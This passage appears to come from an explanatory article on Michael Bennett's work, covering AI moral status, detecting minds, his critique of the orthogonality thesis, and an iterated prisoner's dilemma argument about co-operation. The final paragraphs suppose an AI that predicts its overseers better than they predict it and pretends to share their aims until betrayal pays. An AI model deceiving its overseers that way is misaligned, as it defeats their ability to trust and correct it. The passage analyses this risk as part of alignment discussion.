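Bennett's remarks on moral status in these papers are brief. He writes that if Chord is even plausible, identical behaviour does not show that a parallel system and its sequential copy have the same experience. He thinks people could therefore reasonably disagree about their moral status, particularly where a system could have experiences that feel good or bad. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's defence of precaution and recommends being conservative about deploying systems whose ingredients all occur within a short window but coincide only in a much longer one, or never. Perrier and Bennett add that moral status is harder to judge when an agent has no stable identity, because it is unclear whose experience is in question.

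Bennett builds experience out of attraction and repulsion, so his theory also seems to imply that a machine built as he describes would have states that felt good or bad to it. Anyone who thinks the capacity to suffer gives a being moral status would then have reason to protect the machine.

Observers could also fail to notice such a machine. In Bennett's example, an observer who starts at even odds and can't decode a mind's signal ends up only about 1% sure that a mind is present, because the signal fits that hypothesis a hundred times worse than the alternative. With the same difference in fit, even an observer who starts 99% sure falls to about 50%. These figures don't measure how common such minds are. Bennett also warns of the opposite mistake, in which a simple controller looks intentional. That seems the more pressing worry with language models, because they produce fluent sentences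 about themselves.

### Orthogonality and co-operation

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a very capable AI need not care about anything that people care about. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) tries to refute the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. He called this claim the "strong" orthogonality thesis in the first version of the preprint but dropped the adjective in the second.

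His argument extends the criticism of computational dualism. He now counts AIXI's reference computer as a kind of body and says that every agent depends on its body in the same way, so intelligence depends on embodiment. He also argues that a body is never neutral between goals. For example, a cleaning robot without a dirt sensor will be poor at keeping floors clean however well it plans, though it might be excellent at patrolling. If intelligence depends on the body and the body favours some goals, intelligence and goals are not independent.

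Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept nearly all of this. The thesis is that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", a wording that the LessWrong essay *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues. Bennett's premise that any policy can be optimal in the right body helps the defenders, because the designer can choose a body to suit the goal. For example, a designer who wants clean floors can add a dirt sensor. Yudkowsky also defends a stronger form of the thesis, in which pursuing a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. A body's limitations would count as part of the difficulty of achieving the goal.

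Bennett's argument counts against the idea that one can hold an agent's body and competence fixed and swap in any goal. This bears on which goals are likely, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes from which goals are possible. The argument would be reassuring only if someone also showed that the bodies of actual AI systems favour goals that are good for people, and the dependence of intelligence on embodiment doesn't show that.

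A separate argument in Bennett's thesis could offer some reassurance. Bennett observes that the second-order self that lets Alice explain herself to Bob also lets her deceive him. But if Bob can predict her intentions accurately, she must actually intend to co-operate to convince him. She has more reason to do so if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round when both co-operate and 1 when both betray, and a player who betrays a co-operating partner gets 5. If the partner never co-operates again after a betrayal, honest co-operation earns more points on average whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

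The argument has exceptions where these conditions fail. In a brief relationship, the gain from one betrayal can outweigh everything that comes later. If Alice can predict Bob better than he can predict her, she can pretend to share his aims for as long as it suits her. Bennett claims only that accurate prediction "may" cancel the advantage of betrayal, and he accepts in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* that co-operation between humans and AIs fails when their goals diverge. The argument is least reassuring about AIs far more capable than their overseers, which worry people most, because such an AI would probably predict its overseers much better than they could predict it.
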